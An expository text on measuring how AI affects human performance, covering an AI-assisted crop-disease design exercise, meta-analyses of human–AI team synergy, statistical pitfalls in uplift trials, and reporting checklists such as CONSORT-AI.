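A later system card, for Claude Mythos 5, gives some evidence of what happens when experts have AI too. Anthropic paired each of six biologists with a person skilled at using AI and asked the pairs to design a defence against a crop disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the AI cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

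That may be right, but six teams are too few to establish it. If all six were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance. Every team used AI, so we don't know how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. Every team also had someone skilled with AI, so the result may not apply to a biologist working alone.

Several expert testers of Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, but one warned that people may fail to notice errors outside their own field. Chemistry testers of Mythos 5 found that the model provided more capability to users with more expertise. Both can be true, because novices may gain the most while experts with AI still produce the best work.

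Whether AI helps novices affects which people developers should test. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of chemical and biological (CB) risk, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, so its assessment focuses on whether AI can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. Assuming that novices can get this help is a reasonable precaution, but it doesn't show how much help they get. The evidence about experts comes mostly from groups of a dozen people or fewer, and MCNAIR urges Anthropic to run larger evaluations with human participants.

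## Meta-analyses and why they disagree

Few trials are large enough to show how AI affects people of different skill levels, and the trials described so far have found different effects. A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of many studies. It can give a more precise average than any single trial and compare kinds of task and participant that no single trial covers. But those comparisons are not randomised, so if studies of experts get different results from studies of novices, the reason may be the tasks or the AI systems rather than the participants' expertise.

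### Putting different studies on one scale

One study may measure accuracy, another minutes, and a third the quality of an essay. To combine them, researchers convert each result into an effect size, which has no units. A common one is Hedges' g:

g = J × (team average − comparison average) / standard deviation of people's scores

J corrects for small samples. It is about 0.98 with 20 people in each group and gets closer to 1 as the groups get larger. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

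In the earlier example, the human alone got 70 questions right, the AI alone 80 and the team 76. Suppose these are averages for a large group of people whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Then the team's g is about 0.6 compared with the human alone and −0.4 compared with the AI alone.

The value of g also depends on how much participants' scores vary. If the standard deviation were 5 points instead of 10, the same six-point gain would give a g of 1.2. A study of similarly skilled specialists can therefore report a larger effect than a study of the general public, even if the AI raises both groups' scores by the same number of points.

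### What 106 experiments found on average

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the human alone, the AI alone and the team. Many tested several conditions, so they used a model that accounts for correlation between results from the same experiment.

On average, teams showed augmentation, doing better than humans alone (g = 0.64, 95 percent interval 0.53 to 0.74). They didn't show synergy, because they did worse than the better of the human and the AI (g = −0.23). They beat the worse of the two by 1.14, which fits the theorem from Kong and colleagues' model that a team shouldn't do worse than both.

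| Comparisons included | Effect sizes | Team compared with the better of human and AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Human better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |

In a decision task, people choose between options or give a number. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks suit teams because the work mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts an AI can fill in. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but there were only 34 effect sizes for creation tasks, so it isn't clear that teams achieved synergy on them.

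The overall average of −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular team. An estimated 98 percent of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies, not sampling error. The true effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1, so if they follow a bell curve, roughly 42 percent are positive. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, a similar share of the raw effect sizes (140 of 315) were positive.

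The 0.64 figure may also be too high. Small experiments tended to report larger gains over humans alone, which can happen when researchers or journals leave disappointing results unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern when they compared teams with the better of the human or AI alone.

### Relative skill and expertise

Whether the human or the AI performed better alone predicted synergy much more strongly than most other features Vaccaro and colleagues examined. This is partly a matter of definition, because when the human is better alone, the human's score is the benchmark, so synergy and augmentation are the same. The 0.46 in the table means that AI tended to help even people who outperformed it. People who performed worse than the AI gained more, about 0.74, but they started about 1.3 standard deviations behind it, so even with its help they scored well below the AI alone.

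Relative skill depends on team composition, since whether a doctor is the stronger or weaker member of a team depends on which AI they work with.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI are also better at deciding when to trust it. That may be true, but the pattern could appear even if everyone judged the AI's answers equally well. Suppose a person corrects half of the AI's mistakes and replaces 5 percent of its right answers with wrong ones. If the AI gets 80 of 100 questions right, the person fixes 10 mistakes and spoils 4 right answers, so the team scores 86. If the AI gets 95 right, the person fixes 2.5 mistakes on average and spoils 4.75 right answers, so the team scores slightly under 93, which is worse than the AI alone. At these rates, the team beats the AI only when the AI's accuracy is below about 91 percent.

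When an AI is much better than its users, they may also become less likely to correct its errors. Campagner and colleagues describe this as a "dominance trap" in their analysis of seven clinical case studies. A stronger AI would then leave people fewer errors to correct, and they would correct a smaller share of them.

Expertise, by contrast, made no visible difference. The average was −0.23 both for experiments with experts and for those with non-experts. The gains over humans alone were also nearly identical, at 0.63 for experts and 0.67 for non-experts.

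These averages don't show that AI affects experts and novices in the same way. An expert may be better than the AI in one experiment and worse than it in the next, and the expert average mixes the two. If the AI alone is better than the human alone in 69 percent of comparisons, then an effect of −0.54 in those comparisons and 0.46 in the rest averages out to −0.23, whoever the participants are. Experts and non-experts could easily have similar averages if researchers gave the experts harder tasks or stronger AI systems. A study that gives both groups the same cases and the same AI, as some of the skin cancer studies did, is better evidence about expertise than a comparison between studies.

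Relative skill may also explain a trend over time. The average was −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 and −0.47 for 2021, but 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper about overseeing AI systems, notes that the 2022–23 studies showed no overall effect in either direction. Between 2020 and 2022, the team's gain over humans alone hardly changed, going from 0.64 to 0.58, while its result compared with the AI alone rose from −0.21 to 0.82. The difference between these two measures suggests that the AI was about 0.85 standard deviations better than people in the 2020 experiments and about 0.24 worse in the 2022 ones. Researchers may therefore have moved to tasks that were harder for their AI systems, rather than become better at designing teams.

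### A benchmark that tends to be too high

The test for synergy compares the team with the human or the AI, whichever scored higher. Both scores depend partly on luck, and the higher one is more likely to have been raised by it. Suppose a group of people and an AI are both 75 percent accurate in the long run, but in one experiment the people score 73 percent and the AI scores 78. The benchmark is then 78, three points too high. The team's score isn't biased upward in this way, because the researchers use it whether it is high or low.

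Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, discuss the same problem, called the winner's curse, in experiments where a company adopts whichever option scored best. The average of the higher of two noisy scores can't be lower than the higher of the two true scores, and it is usually above it. If the luck follows a bell curve, the benchmark is too high on average by

s × φ(d/s) − d × Φ(−d/s)

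d is the true gap between the human and the AI, and s is the standard error of the difference between their scores. φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ, as before, is the area under the curve to the left of that point. When the human and the AI are equally good, d is 0 and the bias is about 0.4 × s. The bias shrinks quickly as the gap grows.

The size of the bias depends partly on which questions the researchers want to draw conclusions about. If they care only about the questions in the experiment, an AI that always gives the same answers has an exact score, and the only random error comes from which people took part. With 50 people working alone, s is about 0.14 standard deviations, so the bias is at most 0.06.

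Luck in the choice of questions also matters if researchers want to draw conclusions about the whole type of task. Vaccaro and colleagues mention experiments with between 15 and 500 images or other items. With 15 questions, the score of an AI that is 75 percent accurate has a standard error of about 11 points. If we treat the human average as exact, the benchmark is too high on average by about 4.5 points when the human and the AI are equally good, 2.4 points when the true gap is 5 points, and 0.7 points when it is 13. With 500 questions, the bias is 0.8 points when they are equally good and almost zero when the gap is 5 points.

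If people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a bias of 4.5 points lowers g by 0.45. That is enough to make a team with real synergy appear to have none, so short experiments with an evenly matched human and AI are poorly suited to detecting synergy. The bias probably explains only a small part of the pooled result, though. The AI led by about 1.3 standard deviations on average in the experiments where it was better, and the human led by about 1.8 in those where the human was better. For gaps that large, the bias is around 0.07 or less even with 15 questions. Some experiments will have had much smaller gaps, but the bias is far too small to account for the −0.54 in experiments where the AI was better alone.

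*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) points out that a group can show synergy on average even if no individual does. Suppose one person scores 60 alone, another scores 90, and the AI scores 80. The benchmark is the higher of the human average, 75, and the AI's score, so it is 80. If the weaker person copies the AI and the stronger one ignores it, they score 80 and 90 with AI access, for an average of 85. The study would report five points of synergy, even though neither person scored higher than they or the AI would have alone. This discrepancy is more likely when a study mixes novices and experts.

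### Outcome feedback

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same 74 papers and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They argue that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn how to use the AI. A typical experiment had a single session of about 30 questions with no practice beforehand. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with outcome feedback, which tells participants the right answer after they respond. Without it, participants can't easily work out when the AI is reliable.

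| | Without feedback (95% interval) | With feedback (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Experiments where the AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Both intervals for experiments with feedback include zero, so the evidence doesn't establish that feedback produces synergy. There is stronger evidence that feedback improves results when the AI gives explanations. In those experiments, results were 0.60 higher with feedback (interval 0 to 0.94), and the data supported a model with this difference over one without it by a factor of 21. Across all experiments, the factor was only 2.4, which is weak evidence, and there was no sign that feedback mattered without explanations. Berger and colleagues think that explanations help mainly when people can check whether the AI was right.

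That is a reasonable idea, but the evidence for it comes from very few experiments. Only 24 effect sizes had both feedback and explanations. One paper, Bansal and colleagues' study of reviews and law school questions, supplied at least 36 of the 98 effect sizes with feedback. The people and the AI in that study were fairly evenly matched, which would make synergy easier to achieve with or without feedback. To check whether other features could explain the difference, Berger and colleagues added each of Vaccaro and colleagues' features to the analysis in turn. The direction of the result stayed the same in all 12 versions, but testing features one at a time can't rule out several acting together.

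None of the studies randomly assigned who received feedback, so the reanalysis can't show that feedback caused the better results. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that would test this. Most of the papers also reported only an average over the whole session. If people learn as they go, that average understates how well they work with the AI by the end. In three datasets with results for each question, participants learned to follow a better AI, but only when they had useful signals to learn from. The raters in the DeepMind fact-checking study may also have improved with practice.

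Berger and colleagues' numbers also come from a different statistical method, which averages over many models, including some that correct for publication bias. Averaging their −0.17 and 0.12, weighted by the number of effect sizes, gives about −0.09, while Vaccaro and colleagues report −0.23. So it would be a mistake to attribute the whole difference between 0.12 and −0.23 to feedback.

The more relevant average depends on the job. Customer support agents get feedback quickly, but a doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, or may never find out. An experiment that reveals the correct answer after every case could therefore overstate how well doctors will learn to use an AI at work.

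### Problems that participants couldn't solve

When a team does worse than its AI, researchers often conclude that people relied on the AI badly. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that many experiments can't support this conclusion, because even an ideal reasoner couldn't have found the best answer from what participants were told. They examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. In 39, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 studies gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and only 7 did so in every condition.

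Hullman and colleagues give the example of an experiment where people decide whether to book a flight that might be delayed. The researchers tell them that the AI's predictions are 80 percent accurate, but not how often flights are delayed. Suppose the AI is right about 80 percent of the delayed flights and 80 percent of the punctual ones. If half of all flights are delayed, a flight the AI predicts will be late has an 80 percent chance of being late. If only a tenth are delayed, the chance is 31 percent. If booking a late flight is as bad as skipping a punctual one, participants should follow the AI's warning in the first case and ignore it in the second. A participant who doesn't know how common delays are can't tell which case applies.

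This could also distort comparisons between novices and experts. Someone who works at an airport might know roughly how often flights are late, while other participants would have to guess. The airport worker would then seem more skilled at using AI, when the advantage came from knowing a fact that the researchers could have told everyone.

Participants may also not know what to aim for. In 25 of the 39 studies, the researchers scored answers by a different rule from the one that set participants' pay, and in 14 they paid everyone a flat amount.

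Scores can be correct even when information is missing. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can still show whether AI access changed people's performance. A finding that the team scored lower than the AI also remains true, but the reason could be the instructions rather than poor judgment, and better instructions might improve the result.

### Generative AI and current models

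Most of the AI systems in the 2024 meta-analysis couldn't converse or write essays. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the analysis using only studies of generative AI. AI agents found the papers, decided which qualified and extracted the numbers, and they will keep adding new studies. The October 2026 results cover 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis.

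| | 2024 meta-analysis | AutoAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Team compared with human alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Team compared with the better of human and AI | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes in the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

The pattern is the same, but the second comparison uses only the 54 of 451 experiments that measured the AI alone, and these may not be typical. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results changes the average from −0.35 to −0.20. Smaller experiments again reported larger gains over humans alone.

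People again gained more when the AI was better than they were. Crowdworkers, who do small tasks online for pay, gained less than other participants. AI explanations were associated with larger gains over humans working alone, whereas the 2024 analysis found no effect of explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as exploratory because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and the features overlap.

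Teams in which the human and the AI did different parts of the work also did better. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had divided the work in advance, and their results were mixed. In one, an AI classified the images it was more confident about and passed the rest to a person. The team got 84 percent right, compared with 67 percent for people alone and 75 percent for the AI alone. In another, people edited summaries that an AI had written. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's 4.7 but worse than the 5.8 for summaries people wrote themselves.

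The AI agents that carried out the analysis could have introduced errors. A second AI system checked the extracted numbers for 30 papers and found no mistakes in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. But two AI systems can make the same mistake, and the human checks were also small.

Neither meta-analysis's average measures how much today's models help. Even the newer one covers older models, because it includes only peer-reviewed papers, and better models are usually available by the time a paper passes review.

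The results on relative skill are more useful for predicting how better models will change study results. In the 2024 data, the AI was better alone in about 67 percent of comparisons. Suppose that share rises to 90 percent, while the average effect stays at −0.54 where the AI is better alone and 0.46 where the human is. The overall average would then fall to −0.44, even if people used AI as well as before. So as models improve, studies will probably find synergy less often on the same tasks, although people may gain more from using AI.

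A team that does worse than its AI on average could still be worth having. A reviewer of the 2024 paper argued, in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, that people supervise strong AI systems mainly to catch rare but serious errors, which average performance doesn't capture. Suppose an AI makes 10 dangerous mistakes in 10,000 cases, and a supervisor catches 9 of them but introduces 50 harmless errors. The team gets 41 fewer answers right than the AI alone, but a hospital might still pay for the supervision.

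## How to design, analyse and report a study

Many of the disagreements so far depend on something the researchers didn't measure, such as how the AI would have scored alone or how skilled the participants were before they used it. Better planning could fix much of this. Other problems are harder to avoid, because AI systems change quickly and almost anyone can use one, including people in the control group.

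### What practitioners struggle with

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues, a team led from the research institute RAND, interviewed 16 people who had run, or were running, trials of language models with human participants. The trials ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. The team had approached 53 people, and only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company. The interviews are a good guide to what can go wrong, but they don't show how often it does or how well the proposed remedies work.

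Choosing what the control group may use is difficult now that so much ordinary software includes AI. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants, so a study always measures an AI's effect relative to some earlier tool. Interviewees wanted researchers to name the tool or way of working that the AI replaces, and to agree on standard control conditions for common settings. Standard conditions would make studies easier to compare, but they would go out of date. A second control group, perhaps one with last year's AI, would keep the comparison relevant but leave fewer participants in each group. Splitting 300 people into three equal groups instead of two makes the margin of error on each comparison about 22 percent wider.

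Uneven AI skill causes a different problem. The interviewee from the AI company expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. Researchers can screen people for AI skill, train everyone, or balance skill between the groups. Screening and training both change whom the result applies to. For example, a trial that begins with a course measures what AI does for people who have taken the course. Another interviewee complained that studies often confuse how well people use AI now with how well they will use it after a few more years' practice. A decision about releasing a model may depend on how well people will use it later, which a trial of today's beginners doesn't measure.

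Models can also change during a study. An interviewee working on a cybersecurity trial noticed that the same model had started refusing many more requests than when the team designed the experiment. Developers could fix this by guaranteeing researchers a frozen, numbered version, but researchers may find that hard to negotiate, and by the end of a long study the frozen version may be well behind what people use. If an update reaches everyone at once, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the result applies to a mixture of two systems. The problem is worse if most of the novices took part before the update and most of the experts after it, because the model version then confounds the comparison between them. Recruiting both groups throughout the study avoids this.

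People in the control group may use AI anyway, which researchers call contamination. This is less of a problem in drug trials where, as one interviewee said, the control group probably can't get the drug. Researchers can monitor participants, lend them restricted laptops, block websites, or offer an amnesty afterwards so people can admit to cheating without losing their pay. But close supervision makes the work less realistic. Paying people for good results makes them try harder, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

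Participants can also pass on what they learn from the AI to colleagues who don't have it. Assigning whole teams or classes to one condition reduces this, but it requires more people, because members of a team tend to resemble each other. The sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the size of each team and ρ (rho) is the correlation between members' scores. With teams of ten and a ρ of 0.1, the study needs 1.9 times as many people.

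The last common complaint was missing documentation. One interviewee said that developers' reports are often unclear about whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did a long planning exercise. Some details of a biosecurity trial are too dangerous to publish. Researchers could publish the rest and show the sensitive parts to vetted readers, although everyone else would then have to trust those readers. A research team with enough bargaining power can get a contract that protects its right to publish.

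### Five scores instead of three

To find out whether AI helps novices more than experts, researchers need both groups, each with and without AI, plus the AI alone. The earlier example of an AI that adds 15 points for novices and takes 5 from experts could look like this:

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 50% | 65% | +15 points |
| Experts | 80% | 75% | −5 points |
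| AI alone | – | 70% | – |

The difference between the two changes, 20 points here, is called an interaction. Comparing these results with the AI-alone score also shows that the novices would have done better by copying the AI, and that the best option is an expert working without it.

The AI-alone score is usually the easiest of the five to collect. The same version of the AI that participants used should answer the same items, with the same freedom to write out its reasoning. One run isn't enough, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If a model has an 80 percent chance of getting each of 20 questions right, its score on a single run has a standard error of about 9 points, and averaging ten runs cuts that to under 3. For essays or plans, graders should receive the AI's work unlabelled and mixed in with everyone else's.

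Researchers should measure participants' expertise before anyone learns which group they are in. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises testing both domain expertise and AI skill at this stage. Job titles are a poor substitute for these tests, as the Procter & Gamble experiment showed.

Once researchers have test scores, they can randomise within bands of similar expertise, which is called stratified randomisation. This matters a lot in small trials. Suppose researchers randomly choose 20 people from a pool of 20 novices and 20 experts and give them AI. About one time in nine, 13 or more novices will end up in the same group. If experts score 30 points higher than novices, a split of 13 to 7 makes the two groups differ by 9 points even if the AI has no effect. Randomly assigning ten novices and ten experts to each group prevents this imbalance.

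*Principles and Guidelines* recommends stratifying in any trial with fewer than 500 people, but a small trial can balance only a limited number of traits. Three levels of domain expertise, three levels of AI skill and two locations make 18 bands, so a trial of 60 people would have only three or four in each.

### The same people twice, or two separate groups

Researchers can have everyone work both with and without AI, or compare two separate groups. The first design compares people with themselves, so differences in ability between participants don't affect the comparison. It needs only (1 − r)/2 times as many people, where r is the correlation between participants' scores in the two conditions. If r is 0.5, the study needs a quarter as many people, which is a big advantage when the participants are scarce experts, though each person does twice the work.

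When each participant works both with and without AI, the first session can affect the second. Suppose AI adds 10 points to a participant's score and practice adds 4 points to whichever session comes second. People who use the AI second will seem to gain 14 points from it, and people who use it first will seem to gain 6. If researchers randomly assign half the participants to each order (a crossover design), the average gain is 10 points, which is the true effect of the AI.

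Randomising the order doesn't deal with carry-over, where using the AI changes how people later work without it. The AI can look less useful because people learned from it. If people who use the AI first learn something that adds another 6 points to their solo score, their apparent gain from the AI falls from 6 points to 0, and the overall average gain falls from 10 to 7.

A gap of several weeks between sessions, as in studies of radiologists, helps people forget particular cases but won't make them forget a skill. Carry-over seems likely in long studies, since customer support agents who had used an AI for months still worked faster when it broke down. Separate groups are therefore safer for long studies and for any study of learning.

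A third option is to have everyone work alone first, as in the ChatBench experiment, so that the AI can't affect the solo scores. Practice and fatigue can then distort the AI-assisted scores. Riedl and Weidmann checked for this using data from people who did two solo rounds before getting the AI, which let them estimate the effect of simply doing more questions. If anything, their original estimates of the AI's benefit were slightly too low.

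Participants know whether they have AI, so their expectations may affect how hard they try. Researchers can still keep graders from knowing which participants used it.

### Low scorers improve anyway

How far scores regress to the mean depends on the test's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. If people take a second test of the same kind and nothing else changes,

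expected second score = average + reliability × (first score − average)

Suppose the average test score is 60 and the reliability is 0.5. Without any AI, people who scored 50 on the first test will average 55 on the second, and people who scored 70 will average 65. If the researchers introduce a useless AI between the tests, it will appear to help weak participants and hurt strong ones, which is the pattern many studies of expertise look for.

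A control group that takes the second test without AI solves most of this problem. If low scorers gain 12 points with AI and 5 without it, the AI's effect on them is 7 points. Without a control group, researchers can group people by their scores on one set of questions and measure their baseline on another, as Yu and colleagues did.

Neither method makes the pretest more accurate, and an inaccurate pretest also makes real differences look smaller. If the AI's benefit falls by 0.4 points for each extra point of true ability, and the pretest has a reliability of 0.5, the benefit will seem to fall by only 0.2 points for each extra point on the pretest, because half of the variation in pretest scores is luck. Making the test four times as long would raise its reliability from 0.5 to 0.8, and people who scored 10 points below average would then gain only about 2 points by chance.

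### Comparing two effects takes four times the sample

Suppose N people take part, half of them with AI, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the AI's average effect is

2σ / √N

Now suppose half of the participants are novices and half are experts. Each group's effect comes from only N/2 people, so its standard error is √2 times as large. Subtracting one uncertain effect from the other multiplies the error by √2 again, which gives

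4σ / √N

If the standard error doubles, researchers need four times as many participants to bring it back to its original size, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

If σ is 20 points, a trial needs about 126 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting an average effect of 10 points at the usual 5 percent significance level. With equal numbers of novices and experts, it needs about four times as many people, or 500, to detect a 10-point difference between the effects on the two groups, and about 2,000 to detect a 5-point difference. With nine novices for every expert, detecting a difference between the groups takes about 11 times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

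Most of the trials discussed in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues were therefore too small to compare novices with experts, unless the difference was very large or each person worked in both conditions. As with the fact-checking raters, a significant effect in only one group doesn't show that the effect differs between groups.

*Principles and Guidelines* also recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5 percent for new claims about AI's effects, which requires about 70 percent more people. The stricter level makes sense for claims that AI improves productivity, because a false positive could mislead many companies. In a trial of dangerous capabilities, missing a real effect may be the worse mistake, and a stricter level makes that more likely unless the sample grows. Researchers running such trials would do better to report the largest effect their data can't rule out.

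### Points and odds can disagree

Suppose AI raises novices' accuracy from 50 to 70 percent and experts' from 90 to 96 percent.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | 20 | 6 |
| Odds of a right answer, before and after | 1 → 2.33 | 9 → 24 |
| Odds ratio | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| Errors removed | 40% | 60% |

Novices gain more in points, but experts gain more in odds and eliminate a larger share of their errors. Two researchers could therefore analyse the same data correctly and reach opposite conclusions about who benefits more. Many statistical models for right-or-wrong answers, including the one Riedl and Weidmann used, work in log-odds, so a researcher may choose this scale without meaning to.

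Percentage points are usually the better scale for practical decisions. In 100 equally important cases, the AI prevents 20 mistakes by novices and 6 by experts. Odds are useful for modelling because they can't imply an accuracy above 100 percent. Researchers should choose the main scale before they see the data, and publish the percentages with and without AI so that readers can calculate the effect on the other scale.

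The choice of scale can change which group gains more, but it can't turn a gain into a loss. A finding that AI helps novices and hurts experts therefore holds on either scale, while a finding that AI helps both groups but helps novices more may hold on only one.

Very easy or very hard tasks can hide uplift from AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) notes that if most people in the control group can finish the task, an experiment won't find uplift even when the AI provides it. The eight-week biology trial had the opposite problem, because almost everyone failed. Mixing novices and experts makes both problems more likely, since a task that is hard enough for the experts may be impossible for the novices. A pilot study can show whether the tasks vary enough in difficulty for both groups to have room to improve.

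### People and questions are both samples

As in the studies of radiologists, the analysis should treat both the people and the questions as samples. A model with random effects does this:

log-odds of a right answer = μ + uᵢ + qⱼ + AI × (β + bᵢ + cⱼ)

μ is the starting level, uᵢ is how able person i is, and qⱼ is how easy question j is. AI is 1 if the person had AI and 0 if not, and β is its average effect. bᵢ is how much more or less than average person i benefits, and cⱼ is how much more or less the AI helps on question j. The model treats each u, q, b and c as a random draw from a bell curve and estimates how wide each curve is. To compare novices with experts, researchers add a term for the extra effect of AI on experts.

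Leaving out b means assuming that AI helps everyone equally. If a few participants happen to be very good at using it, the researchers will be too confident that other people would benefit as much as the participants did.

Leaving out c causes the same mistake about questions. Suppose an AI is right on 15 of 20 questions, and it raises people's accuracy by 20 points when it is right and lowers it by 20 when it is wrong. The average gain is 10 points. On another 20 questions of the same kind, the AI might be right on only 12, and the average gain would be 4 points. If the AI is right on 75 percent of such questions in general, the choice of 20 questions alone gives the average gain a standard error of about 4 points. Recruiting more participants wouldn't reduce it. This is why Riedl and Weidmann couldn't confirm synergy on the law school questions, even with hundreds of participants.

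Random effects for questions are unnecessary when the questions in the study are the whole population of interest, for example if a university only wants to know how AI affects scores on one particular exam.

The same model gives more reliable estimates for individuals, because it pulls extreme results towards the average, and does so more strongly when there is less data for a person. If a programmer seems to save 60 percent of their time over four tasks, part of that saving is probably due to chance.

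### Broken rules and missing people

When some of the control group use AI anyway, removing them from the analysis can bias the result, though interviewees in the study by Paskov and colleagues mentioned it as one remedy. Suppose 80 people in a control group would score 65 without AI and the other 20 would score 40, for an average of 60. If those 20 are the ones who use AI, removing them raises the control group's average to 65, and the estimated benefit of AI is 5 points too low.

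*Principles and Guidelines* recommends keeping everyone in the group that chance assigned them to, whatever they did afterwards. This is called an intention-to-treat analysis. It keeps the comparison fair, but it measures the effect of being offered AI, which is smaller than the effect of using it if the groups overlap. A second calculation corrects for this:

effect of using AI = difference between the groups / difference in the share who used AI

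If 90 percent of the AI group and 20 percent of the control group used AI, and the AI group scored 7 points higher, the estimated effect of using AI is 7 / (0.9 − 0.2), or 10 points. This estimate applies to people who use AI when allowed and don't otherwise. It is valid only if the assignment affected scores solely by changing who used AI, which would be false if people in the control group got discouraged and stopped trying.

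Dropouts are harder to correct for because nobody knows how they would have done. Say each group starts with 100 people. In the AI group, 90 finish and 54 of them succeed (60 percent), while in the control group 80 finish and 40 succeed (50 percent). Among those who finished, the gain is 10 points. If all the AI group's dropouts would have succeeded and all the control group's would have failed, the gain is 24 points, and in the opposite case it is a loss of 6. The true effect is probably far from both extremes. Readers can work out this range only if the researchers report how many people left each group. The range also doesn't account for people who never signed up, such as the programmers who stayed out of METR's second trial because they refused to work without AI.

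### What existing guidelines cover

Medicine has the most developed rules for reporting trials. The main checklist is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials). Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) added 14 items for AI, known as CONSORT-AI, in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. Researchers who follow CONSORT-AI report which version of the AI they used, what expertise its users needed, how its output fed into decisions, and the results of any error analysis. The underlying CONSORT checklist covers dropouts, the treatment each group received, and both absolute and relative effects for yes-or-no outcomes, which would show the disagreement between percentage points and odds.

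CONSORT-AI has no item for the AI's score when it works alone. Its items on expertise concern what the system requires of its users, so researchers could report that the AI was "for radiologists" without reporting how good these radiologists were. It also suits image classifiers better than chatbots, because researchers can describe once the type and quality of scan that a classifier receives, whereas a chatbot receives whatever each user types. CONSORT-AI leaves out systems that keep learning from new data, because Liu and colleagues knew of no concrete examples in healthcare at the time.

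DECIDE-AI is for an earlier stage, when clinicians first try an AI system with real patients. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces its checklist, which has 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones. It puts more emphasis than CONSORT-AI on the people using the AI, including who the intended users are and how the system will fit into patients' care. But small early studies often have no control group, so a study can follow DECIDE-AI and still be unable to measure uplift, let alone synergy.

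Reporting checklists are still being adapted to generative AI. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) is an international consensus guideline for medical studies of these models. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, reviewed how closely medical trials follow CONSORT-AI and tried to separate researchers' omissions from items that don't suit generative AI. The distinction matters because reminding researchers to follow a checklist won't help if it has the wrong items.

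All of these are for medicine. *Principles and Guidelines* covers any field and gives the fullest advice on expertise, recommending that researchers measure it, balance it and plan the sample size around it. It also suggests stating each result in one sentence that names the people, the task, the AI, the comparison, the size of the effect and the period. For the first METR trial, that might be: "Among 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects in early 2025, permission to use AI increased the time per task by 19 percent (2 to 39 percent), compared with no AI." A reader would be unlikely to apply that result to beginners.

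Even so, none of its 33 recommendations is to include a score for the AI working alone, so a study could follow all of them and still not show whether the people added anything. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the recommendations leads to better research.

### A reporting checklist

The right-hand column shows whether CONSORT (in its 2010 version) or CONSORT-AI already covers each entry.

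| What to report | Error it prevents | Already covered? |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants:** how researchers recruited them, and their tested domain expertise and AI skill | Applying a result about novices to experts, or the reverse | Partly: eligibility, but no skill test |
| **Team and decision rights:** how many people and AI systems, what each does, and who makes the final decision | Crediting the AI with the effect of an extra person, or treating an adviser like a teammate | Partly: how the AI's output fed into decisions |
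| **Model version:** exact version, settings, tools, dates of use and any changes during the study | Taking a result about an old model for one about a current model | Yes, for the version |
| **Control condition:** permitted tools, time allowed, and how many people used AI anyway | Mistaking a weak comparison for a powerful AI | Mostly |
| **All three scores:** human alone, AI alone and team, on the same items | Mistaking augmentation for synergy | No AI-alone score |
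| **Results by expertise:** scores with and without AI for each group, the number of people in each, and the difference between the effects with its interval | Missing harm to one group behind a good average, or a reversal caused by uneven groups | Only if researchers analysed subgroups |
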